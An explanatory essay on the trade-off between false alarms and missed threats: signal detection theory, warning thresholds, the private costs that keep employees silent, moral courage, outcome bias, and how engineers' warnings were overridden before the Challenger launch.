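# False alarms, missed threats and the courage to warn in high-stakes institutions

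## Two kinds of error and where to set the threshold for a warning

Institutions that watch for rare disasters can make two kinds of error. They can raise a false alarm, warning of a threat that turns out not to exist, or they can miss a real threat because nobody gives a warning or acts on one. Space agencies, intelligence services, health authorities, weather offices, airlines and banks all have to trade these errors off against each other, as do the companies that now run automated systems to monitor how people use AI models. The problem is partly arithmetic and partly human, because a warning usually starts with someone who has to decide whether to speak. An institution that punishes false alarms gives that person a reason to keep quiet about doubtful evidence, including evidence that would have proved right.

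Without the arithmetic, though, nobody can tell whether a particular false alarm was a mistake or simply the price of a sensible policy. A decision whether to warn has four possible outcomes:

| | The threat is real | There is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Silence** | Miss | Correct silence |

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of decisions like this, in which someone has to answer yes or no on inconclusive evidence. It began with radar, where an operator had to tell the echo of an aircraft from random interference, but the same kind of decision comes up almost everywhere. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists many examples, including whether a suitcase contains explosives and whether an approaching plane intends to attack a ship.

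### Overlapping evidence

Their main example is glaucoma, which doctors look for by measuring pressure inside the eye. Suppose (the numbers are only illustrative) that healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40, and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. A reading below 10 means the eye is healthy, and one above 40 means it is diseased. A reading between 10 and 40 can come from either kind of eye, however carefully the gauge is read.

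The doctor needs a threshold, a reading at or above which to diagnose glaucoma. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) compare several in *Better Decisions through Science*, a plain-language version of the same work. With the threshold at 20, the doctor catches 90 percent of the diseased eyes, but half of the people with healthy eyes get a false alarm. At 35, very few healthy people get a false alarm, but more than half of the patients with glaucoma go untreated. At 10, the doctor misses almost no cases, but a great many healthy people undergo needless worry and treatment.

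One can do this for every threshold and plot the results, with the percentage of real cases caught on the vertical axis and the percentage of harmless cases wrongly flagged on the horizontal axis. The points form a bowed line from the bottom left corner, where the doctor never says yes, to the top right, where the doctor always does. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Swets and colleagues trace it to Second World War radar. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) gives a slightly different history, in which wartime researchers studied how each rate changes with the threshold, post-war radar theorists first plotted one rate against the other, and Tanner and Swets then brought the graph into psychology.

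Moving the threshold means moving along the curve, which always trades one error for the other. In a breast cancer example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who recommends further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5 percent catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the radiologist lowers the threshold to 2 percent, with no change in skill, the number of cancers caught rises to 95 and the number of false alarms rises to 50.

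Better evidence can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, because it separates the two overlapping distributions and raises the whole curve. Swets and colleagues report an experiment from 1988 in which six general radiologists read 118 mammograms in their usual way and then, months later, read them again with a checklist of visual features and a computed probability of cancer. Unaided, they caught 67 percent of the cancers at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. With the aid, they could catch 80 percent at the same false-alarm rate, or still catch 67 percent at a false-alarm rate of 8 percent. In a hospital that sees 1,000 such cases, about a third of them malignant, that means 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms. The hospital could also split the gain between the two.

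Anyone judging an institution from its record needs to know its misses as well as its false alarms, because a drop in false alarms may mean that the institution has acquired better instruments or only that it has become more reluctant to warn. For rare threats, there may be hardly any misses to count.

### The threshold that costs least

Where on the curve to stand depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, once all the evidence is in. Let C_false be the cost of warning when there is no threat and C_miss the cost of silence when there is one, each counted as the excess over what the right choice would have cost. Someone who warns has a chance of 1 − p of being wrong, so the expected cost of a warning is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. Warning is cheaper whenever

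(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which, solved for p, gives

**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

The right-hand side is the warning threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 percent, and a warning is justified only when the threat is more likely than not. Few people who watch for disasters are in that position. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 5 percent, and if it is 49 times as bad, to 2 percent. These are the two thresholds in the breast cancer example. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio from the threshold. A clinic that uses 5 percent is treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there has thought about it in those terms.

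Now suppose a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold becomes 1/1001, or just under 0.1 percent. An engineer who sees a 1 in 500 chance that a dam will fail should therefore give a warning. The dam will hold in about 499 of 500 such cases. Those false alarms are not evidence that the engineer judged badly, because they are expected when the chance of failure is 1 in 500.

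There is a more general version of the rule, which Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954 and Swets and colleagues reproduce. It separates two things that p lumps together. One is the base rate, meaning how often the threat is really present among all the situations examined. The other is the strength of the evidence in the case at hand, which the theory measures by the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable this evidence would be if the threat were real than if it were not. Their formula also counts the benefits of correct decisions. With those set to zero, one should warn when

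likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate) / base rate × C_false / C_miss

Both rules pick out the same cases, because multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. But the longer version shows the effect of rarity. If the threat is present in one situation out of 10,000, the first factor is 9,999. If the two errors were equally harmful, the evidence would have to be 9,999 times more probable under a real threat than without one. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the requirement falls to about ten times. The threshold depends on the product of the two factors, so it rises with the rarity of the threat and falls with the harm of missing it. Swets and colleagues mention cracks in aircraft wings as a case where people may consider only one of these factors. Such cracks are so uncommon that a lenient threshold would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft,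 even though the lives at stake seem to call for one.

It also follows that a threshold should be set for each use of an instrument, not once for all uses. The makers of the early HIV blood tests set the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm only wastes a pint of good blood. Laboratories then kept the same thresholds when they began using the tests to tell people whether they were infected, where a false alarm frightens someone and leads to more testing. Swets and colleagues also object that the laboratories applied one threshold to military recruits, ordinary blood donors and visitors to methadone clinics, although the base rates of infection in these groups differed enormously.

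### Precision when threats are rare

Rarity also lowers precision, the share of alarms that are true. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a medical test. The disease affects one person in 10,000, and the test detects 99 percent of the people who have it and clears 99 percent of those who do not. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

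Most people's first guess is far too high (Axelsson, a computer engineer, admits that the answer surprised him too). It is easiest to see with whole numbers. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 are healthy, and the test wrongly flags 1 percent of them, which makes 9,999. That is 10,098 positive results, of which 99 are true, or 0.98 percent. In general,

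precision = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

There are so many more healthy people than sick people that 1 percent of the healthy far outnumbers 99 percent of the sick. Psychologists call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy.

Such a detector can still be useful, because an alarm raises the probability of a threat nearly a hundredfold, from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent. Whether that justifies a response again depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for responding is 0.1 percent, and the probability after an alarm is well above it. Counted in units of the harm done by one false alarm, responding to all 10,098 alarms causes 9,999 units of harm and prevents 99,000. If a miss does only 50 times as much harm, the same policy causes 9,999 units to prevent 4,950,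 and the institution would do better to switch the detector off. The break-even point is a ratio of 101 to 1.

Lowering the false-alarm rate raises precision far more than catching more threats does. If the detector in this example caught every threat instead of 99 percent of them, its precision would still be only 0.99 percent. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise precision to 9 percent. Axelsson was concerned with software that watches a computer network for intruders, which needs an even lower false-alarm rate. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log entries a day, about 20 of them from real intrusions. Even if the software recognised all 20, it could flag only about one harmless entry in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms were to be true. If it flagged one in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2 percent. Axelsson doubted that any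 detector of the time could reach the lower rate while still catching a decent share of intrusions, and he concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limited what such systems could do.

### The smoke detector principle

The body also has alarms, such as pain, vomiting and panic, and they often go off needlessly. Randolph Nesse, who works on evolution and medicine, explained this with the same arithmetic in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). He imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. Fleeing uses 300 kilocalories, while an attack that catches the impala unprepared does harm equivalent to 300,000 kilocalories on average. If fleeing gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever the probability of a predator exceeds the energy used in fleeing divided by the harm from an attack, which is 0.001. Nesse and Williams named this the smoke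 detector principle in 1994, because people put up with a smoke detector's frequent false alarms over burnt toast so that it will warn them of a real fire.

His formula is equivalent to the one above, although its denominator contains only the harm. The impala loses something by fleeing whether or not there is a lion, so a miss leaves it worse off than the right choice by the harm minus the loss from fleeing. When this difference is substituted for C_miss, the loss from fleeing cancels out of the denominator.

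The overall share of false alarms depends on the base rate and on how well the evidence separates danger from noise. In the popular version of the argument, *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) supposes that fleeing uses 100 calories and that failing to flee from a lion loses 10,000. He gets a threshold of 1 percent and infers that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms. That is true of responses to noises that only just reach the threshold, but a loud roar is far above it, and responses to roars are usually right. In the earlier article, Nesse calculated the overall share of false alarms for several cases. The first three rows below are his, and the last two apply the same calculation to a threat that is present in one situation out of 10,000. In every row, the loss from a miss is 1,000 times the loss from a response. The evidence from dangerous and from harmless situations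 forms two bell curves, and "separation" is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations.

| Base rate | Separation | Threats caught | Harmless situations that set off an alarm | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 99.9996% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 99.96% | 91.3% | 89% |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 99.93% | about 21% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 44% | 1.6% | 99.7% |
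| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 92% | 0.5% | 98.2% |

(Nesse writes that the better separation leaves the rate of false alarms to harmless cues unchanged. This must be a slip, since his own figure of 65 percent requires that rate to fall to about a fifth.)

When danger is common, the best policy is to respond to nearly everything. When danger is rare, as it is for most of the institutions that concern us, even the policy that does the least total harm can perform poorly. With a separation of two standard deviations, it misses more than half of the real threats, and 997 of every 1,000 warnings it produces are false. Critics could fault an institution with that record for either kind of error, yet moving the threshold in either direction would increase the total harm. Only better evidence helps. At a separation of four, the share of threats missed falls from 56 percent to 8 percent, and false alarms fall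 by two thirds.

In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his own calculations. The result is hard to accept for the person giving the warnings, who may well give a hundred justified warnings of a rare threat and never see one come true.

### Costs that the formula takes for granted

C_false and C_miss are seldom known for rare disasters, although the analysis so far treats them as known numbers. In *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems*, Dillon, Burns and John (2018) built a risk model of airline passenger screening for the US Transportation Security Administration. Tests can show how often a metal detector goes off, but the researchers found that reasonable experts disagreed widely about the indirect economic damage from another attack on an airliner. The cost of a false alarm also varied, because a search that one passenger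 hardly notices may seriously offend another.

Officials who disagree about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm will set different thresholds. If one thinks a miss would be 1,000 times as bad and another thinks 100 times, their thresholds are about 0.1 and 1 percent. If both see the same evidence and agree that the probability of an attack is 0.5 percent, the first should warn and the second should not, though neither has made an error of reasoning. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell concludes in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that settling the trade-off requires a value judgment. In a related debate about what they call inductive risk, philosophers disagree about whether moral and social values should affect how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a claim. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) propose using signal detection theory to determine how large that effect should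 be. They add that setting the threshold also requires knowing the base rate, which people who argue only about values tend to overlook.

The formula also treats each decision in isolation. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, show that the standard advice can reverse when one decision affects the next. In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy each period and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is near or if its reserves run out, and it must build up ten units before it can reproduce. More predators make this animal slower to flee, the opposite of the textbook prediction. Each time it flees, it misses a chance to feed, and if predators are always common, it must later forage in the same danger with lower reserves.

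The reversal holds only when responding to danger uses up reserves and the danger persists. When danger comes in short spells, waiting it out makes sense and the textbook answer applies again. Trimmer and colleagues modelled animals, not organisations, but a hospital or an airline that stops work at every doubtful reading also uses up something it will need later. Strictly speaking, the formula still holds if the two costs include every effect a choice has on later decisions, but they are then much harder to estimate and change with the base rate.

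A false alarm may weaken the response to the next warning. Dillon and colleagues recount that in July 2012, guards at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee ignored an alarm set off by three intruders because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month.

Finally, the formula does not specify whose losses to count. It gives the best threshold for a single party who issues the warning and bears the consequences of both false alarms and misses. In practice these are often different people. Swets and colleagues describe cockpit alarms that go off too often, partly because of lenient thresholds. Pilots have to deal with the disruption, and when they wrote, nobody had required the manufacturers to take false alarms into account. Nesse gives the example of doctors who order more tests than are good for a patient because a missed diagnosis could bring a lawsuit. Such a doctor may apply the formula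 correctly but count only the doctor's own losses. Similarly, the probability above which reporting a danger benefits an employee personally may be far from the threshold that would be best for everybody else.

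## Moral courage and the personal price of a false alarm

An employee deciding whether to warn can do the same calculation as the institution, but with different numbers. Suppose an engineer loses f if the warning turns out to be a false alarm, where f includes all the unpleasant consequences, from a missed promotion to a reputation for fussing. If the warning proves right, the engineer gains r in credit or thanks. If the engineer keeps quiet and the disaster happens, the expected penalty is m, which is the penalty for having known and said nothing multiplied by the chance that anyone finds out. If the engineer keeps quiet and there was no threat, the engineer neither gains nor loses anything.

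If p is again the probability that the threat is real, a warning is worth p × r − (1 − p) × f to the engineer, and silence is worth −p × m. Warning pays when

p × r − (1 − p) × f > −p × m

which rearranges to

**p > f / (f + m + r)**

This is the private threshold. It has the same form as the warning threshold, with f in place of the harm from a false alarm and m + r in place of the harm from a miss. If f and m + r are both 10, the private threshold is 50 percent. An institution for which a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm wants to hear about anything above 0.1 percent. At any probability between 0.1 and 50 percent, a warning helps the institution and hurts the engineer. The engineer who sees a 1 in 500 chance that a dam will fail can expect to lose 9.96 by speaking, almost the whole penalty of 10. The institution will hear none of these warnings unless someone is willing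 to accept a personal loss.

The two thresholds coincide only when the ratio of f to m + r equals the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. Here that ratio is one to a thousand, so the penalty would have to fall from 10 to 0.01. Halving it would lower the private threshold only from 50 to 33 percent. Punishment for silence would have to increase by a similarly large factor, and it is hard to apply because a doubt that nobody voiced usually leaves no record. If m and r are both zero, a person never gains by warning, however strong the evidence. Removing f entirely would go too far, because even a small reward would then make every passing doubt worth reporting.

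### What keeps employees quiet

Employees seem to weigh the personal consequences in roughly this way. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited through part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up.

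Asked why, 30 percent mentioned the fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5 percent feared damage to relationships they depended on. Fewer (22.5 percent) mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. A woman at a consulting firm worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family". Milliken and colleagues suggest that coworkers interpret everything a labeled person does in light of the label, then share less information and cooperate less, until the person's work suffers. If they are right, f is a loss that continues for years, and most of it occurs outside any disciplinary procedure.

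Some interviewees had learned to stay silent from what happened to others. One woman kept quiet because a colleague had raised the same matter and been rebuffed. A single visible punishment can therefore raise the private threshold of everyone who hears about it. Of the 34 interviewees, 26 believed that their colleagues also knew about the problem and were just as reluctant to mention it. This probably keeps m low, because it is hard to hold one person responsible when a whole department has kept quiet.

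The figure of 34 out of 40 does not show how many safety warnings go unspoken. The sample was small, the interviewers asked directly for episodes of silence, and the most common subjects were incompetent colleagues, poor working methods and pay. Milliken and colleagues also doubt that people choose silence purely by calculation. Frightened people more readily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the penalty. If so, an institution with a fairly mild formal penalty f can still lose warnings because people imagine a much larger one.

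A quarter of those interviewed gave a reason that the formula leaves out, which was that speaking up would change nothing. To include it, suppose the engineer also cares about preventing the disaster, puts a value V on doing so, and expects people to act on the warning with probability q. Leaving aside any concern about the harm a false alarm does to others, the private threshold becomes

p > f / (f + m + r + q × V)

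If V is 10,000 and the engineer is certain to be heeded, the threshold is about 0.1 percent, which is what the institution would want. If the engineer has only one chance in ten of being heeded, it rises to 1 percent. If nobody will listen, it goes back to 50 percent, and the engineer's conscience makes no difference. Managers can thus silence conscientious people without punishing anybody, simply by not listening. Morrison, See and Pan found evidence consistent with this in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, including one of healthcare workers. According to a summary from NYU's Stern business school, employees who felt powerless tended to withhold concerns, but much less so when they thought their supervisor was open to input.

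People also stay silent with little weighing of the consequences. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) carried out four studies of taken-for-granted beliefs about speaking up, starting with interviews at a large corporation and then using survey data. Employees held back even suggestions that were meant to help the company. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, the researchers explain that speaking up can feel risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". They measured five such beliefs. One, according to a reader's summary called *Implicit voice theories* (2012), is that a person needs solid data or a solution before speaking. This belief is damaging when the threat is a rare disaster, because people who hold it wait until they are almost certain before they warn anyone, and they may think of waiting as good manners. Lowering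 f would not change their behaviour unless someone also told them that weak evidence was welcome.

### Courage, rashness and confidence

Giving a warning that helps the institution but hurts the person who gives it requires moral courage. *Moral courage* (Kidder, 2005) defines this as a readiness to endure danger for the sake of principle. Kidder's three elements are action based on core values, awareness of the risks, and willingness to endure the hardship. Moral courage differs from physical courage in the kind of danger involved. According to a Publishers Weekly review of the book, also titled *Moral Courage*, the people in Kidder's examples risk career trouble and ostracism more often than injury.

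Psychologists use a narrower definition. *Personality processes of everyday moral courage* (Baumert, 2023) adopts one from Osswald and colleagues and others, in which people show moral courage when they intervene against a violation of their moral principles, gain nothing from it and risk harm to themselves. This implies a perpetrator, so it fits an accountant who exposes a fraud better than an engineer who distrusts a seal, which can fail without anyone doing wrong. James Detert's definition of workplace courage has no such restriction. *Workplace courage* (Detert and Bruno, 2017) reviews the research on the subject, and Hendrick, in a notice of Detert's later book, gives his definition as acts at work "done for a worthy cause despite significant risks perceivable by the actor".

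The last phrase distinguishes courage from confidence. A second engineer might look at the same dam, misread the evidence and be 90 percent sure that it will fail. This engineer expects to be proved right and thanked, so speaking up seems to carry little risk. Both engineers give the same warning, but only the first, who knows that the odds are 499 to 1 against being proved right, is showing courage. Observers may find it hard to tell them apart. Where the private threshold is high, managers will hear more from overconfident people, who overlook the personal risk, than from careful people, who recognise it. That could strengthen the managers' belief that people who raise alarms have poor judgement.

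In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle places courage between cowardice, which is too much fear, and rashness, which is too much confidence. Courageous people face the right things for the right reason, in the right way and at the right time. What is right depends on the circumstances, so the mean is not simply a halfway point. He also lists several states that only resemble courage, including the cheerfulness of people who expect to win and the calm of people who do not know they are in danger. He thought courage in the strict sense concerns death in battle, so applying his account to office life extends it beyond what he meant.

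This helps answer whether someone who warns on poor evidence is courageous. A 0.2 percent chance of failure is poor evidence by everyday standards, but for the dam it is twice what is needed to justify a warning. An engineer who reports it, and says plainly that the dam will probably hold, is right to warn and does so in the right way. If the chance were 0.01 percent, the same report would do more harm than good on average. The engineer would be taking the same personal risk without enough reason, which Aristotle calls rashness. An honest mistake about the probability falls between courage and rashness. How to judge it depends largely on how carefully the engineer looked, and on whether the motive was the danger itself or one of what Kidder calls the counterfeits of moral courage, which City Ethics lists as willfulness, conceitedness and moralization.

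Withholding an alarm can also take courage. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, would have been personally safer if he had passed it on.

### Whether there is a duty to pay the price

Calling an act courageous does not settle whether anyone was obliged to do it. The philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer in his textbook *Business Ethics*, for employees who are considering whether to take a concern about their company to the public. He holds that they are permitted to do so on three conditions:

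1. The company's product or policy threatens serious and considerable harm to the public or to employees.
2. The employee has reported the danger to an immediate superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has exhausted the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

It becomes a duty only on two further conditions:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the danger is serious and likely.
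5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

The fourth condition is the main difficulty for our purposes. A dam failure with a 1 in 500 chance is serious but unlikely, and documentation cannot make it likely. Under this condition, engineers who saw such a chance would never have a duty to tell the public, even if thousands of people lived below the dam.

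De George's defenders can reply that he is discussing public disclosure, where false alarms do more harm. Telling a chief engineer about a doubtful reading may lead to an inspection, whereas telling a newspaper may force a valley to evacuate and ruin a company. People should therefore have stronger evidence before they go outside the organization. This reply is convincing about evidence, but it doesn't resolve a problem with the fifth condition. If personal risk can cancel the duty, a company that punishes its critics harshly enough releases them from any obligation to expose it.

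Michael Davis, another philosopher, pointed out that such conditions also fit badly with people everyone regards as whistleblowers. Roger Boisjoly, for instance, testified publicly about the space shuttle Challenger after it had been destroyed, too late to prevent the harm.

### Judging a warning by what happened

The size of f depends largely on how other people judge a warning once the danger has passed. Experiments suggest that people judge it partly by the result, as well as by the evidence available at the time, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. An engineer who correctly reported a small chance of failure may therefore be blamed when the dam holds.

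Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but it kills 8 percent of patients. The students read two well-separated versions of the case, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. They rated the quality of the physician's thinking on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

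Their second experiment, with 41 participants, included a case in which a physician decided not to order an X-ray. A woman has a 5 percent chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20 percent. The X-ray would detect 80 percent of cancers, with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, so a positive result would raise the probability to only about 17 percent. The physician was right to skip the test because it could not change the treatment. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this decision at −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and at −9.3 when she turned out to have cancer. Apparently, people who keep quiet for good reasons can also expect harsher judgement if disaster follows.

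Disaster seldom follows a warning about a rare threat, however, so outcome bias works almost entirely against the person who gave it. In the third experiment, forty participants rated choices between gambles, with every probability stated and a fair roulette wheel deciding the result. A man who took a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300 received an average rating of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Participants rated a choice lower when the rejected option would have done better, and after a false alarm the rejected option, silence, would always have done better.

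Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass example in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient himself had made the decision, the difference was 0.77. Only 44 participants thought the outcome should be disregarded, a notably smaller share than in the original experiment, and even they showed the bias. The small share suggests that many people who judge by results are following a rule they believe in, so reminding them to be fair may not help much.

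Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. A manager who cannot follow an engineer's analysis might therefore reasonably think a little less of the engineer after a false alarm. How much less depends on how certain the engineer claimed to be. Suppose the engineer warns of a 1 in 500 chance of failure, and the manager thinks it equally likely that the engineer is careful, so that the chance really is 1 in 500, or careless, so that the warnings never come true. After one false alarm, the probability that the engineer is careful falls from 50 percent to 49.95 percent. After 500 false alarms in a row, it is still about 27 percent. If a careful engineer's warnings were instead right 90 percent of the time, one false alarm would lower the probability from 50 percent to 9 percent.

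Punishing an engineer who stated the odds therefore penalises bad luck. One who claimed near certainty has less to complain of.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel brought into the debate in 1976. Nagel compares careless drivers who differ only in whether a child happens to run into the road. Most people blame the driver who kills the child far more, even though they believe that nobody should be blamed for what was outside their control. Similarly, if two engineers report the same 1 in 500 chance that a dam will break and only one dam does, that dam's engineer is remembered for foresight and the other for causing an evacuation.

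Blaming someone is different from judging the quality of their decision, and Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish more severely when the consequences are worse. It is often hard to establish what someone knew, and the amount of damage gives some idea of how negligent they were. This practical argument applies mainly where there is no record. If an engineer's readings and estimate are on file, the manager can look at those instead of the damage.

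### Whether a good institution needs courage

James Detert, who studies workplace courage at the University of Virginia, is wary of executives who ask him to make their staff braver. In Ethical Systems' interview *Courage Is a Competency*, he argues that such a request confirms employees' suspicion that "It's not safe here" and shows no intention of making it safe. The strong version of this view is that an institution that needs courage is badly designed. The arithmetic gives this considerable support, because courage is needed only while the private threshold is above the institution's, and the institution has a good deal of influence over f, m and r.

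Courage is also unreliable. Detert has collected almost 1,000 stories of courage at work and survey answers from another 6,000 to 7,000 people, according to Darden School of Business' *Climbing the Courage Ladder* (2017). He and Evan Bruno used them to build an index of 35 acts that people tend to call courageous. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid*, they report that the more courage an act seems to require, the less often it happens. Both ratings come from the same kind of respondent, and people who dislike their workplace may give gloomy answers to both questions, but the direction is consistent with the private threshold.

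No institutional design removes all the personal risk of raising an alarm. Laws can protect people who report from dismissal, and a company can forbid retaliation, but neither can stop colleagues from avoiding someone who delayed their project. Such rules would largely fail to prevent the labels and damaged relationships that Milliken and colleagues heard about most. Darden School of Business' *Courage in the Workplace* reports that confronting a boss about unethical or illegal behaviour took considerable courage even in workplaces that respondents described as psychologically safe, meaning that people feel able to speak without being punished. Rank helped little, as people at the top and the bottom gave similar answers for almost every act on the index.

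Some researchers treat courage as useful in its own right. In SHRM's *fostering workplace courage can benefit organizations*, an article from an association of personnel managers, the researcher Mitchell compares it to an immune response that corrects errors and abuses before they spread. The comparison seems right for dangers that nobody foresaw when the rules were written, and for cases in which the person who receives the reports is the problem, but it doesn't justify keeping a known penalty for false alarms.

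Suppose reforms cut f from 10 to 1, with m + r still at 10. The private threshold falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, so people would now give every warning in between without having to be brave. But 9 percent is still about 90 times the institution's threshold of 0.1 percent. The engineer with the 1 in 500 chance would still lose by speaking, but the expected loss falls from almost 10 to just under 1, and more people might be willing to bear it.

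## Challenger and Columbia: engineers asked to prove the danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had argued against launching in the cold. They had the courage to warn, and their company at first endorsed the warning, but its managers withdrew it a few hours later. Most of what we know about that evening comes from testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission.

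### What the engineers knew

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. At ignition, the pressure inside forced the joint slightly open, and the first ring had to move into the gap before hot gas got through. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, was fairly confident of a good seal in the first 170 milliseconds, but between 170 and 330 milliseconds one was no longer very likely. He feared that cold would stiffen the first ring and delay its sealing into this second period, when the backup ring might not seal either. He told the Commission that pressing a cold ring into the gap was like shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

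His main evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any flight so far. Afterwards he found jet-black grease between the two rings along almost a third of one joint's circumference, which meant hot gas had got past the first ring. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, he told his superiors that unless they made the joint their first priority, they risked losing a flight and the launch pad.

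For the planned launch time on 28 January, the forecast was about 26°F (−3°C).

### The evening of 27 January

Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented their case by telephone to NASA managers at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said that, given this advice, he could not recommend a launch.

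The NASA managers disputed the reasoning. A flight at 75°F (24°C) in October 1985 had also left soot behind a seal, so temperature did not seem to be the deciding factor. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more. Asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and had been trying to get the relevant test data since October. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. With a limit of 53°F, he said, NASA might be unable to fly until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. NASA officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

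Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, which became thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said management would have to decide. Boisjoly showed his photographs of the soot again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint again. Both gave up when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that, if it failed, the second was in position to seal. Kilminster read this out at about 11 p.m. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

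Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing with the NASA managers in the room. He said he would not want to be the one to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. They told him they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity. But when Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager at the next level up, they discussed the booster recovery ships and did not mention the seals. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

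### Reversing the burden of proof

Lund explained that he changed his mind because Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail, he said. Boisjoly described the meeting the same way.

A contractor usually has to show that its hardware is safe, so if nobody can settle whether a warning is true, the doubt counts in favour of waiting. Requiring engineers to prove the danger reversed that default, and doubt then counted in favour of launching. The engineers' evidence was inconclusive by either standard.

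The Rogers Commission made the same criticism of NASA's response to another warning, about ice on the launch pad, though the ice did not cause the accident. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told NASA on the morning of the launch that it could not assure that flying was safe. NASA's managers did not take this as advice to stop, and the Commission agreed that Rockwell's statement was ambiguous. But the Commission also found that NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

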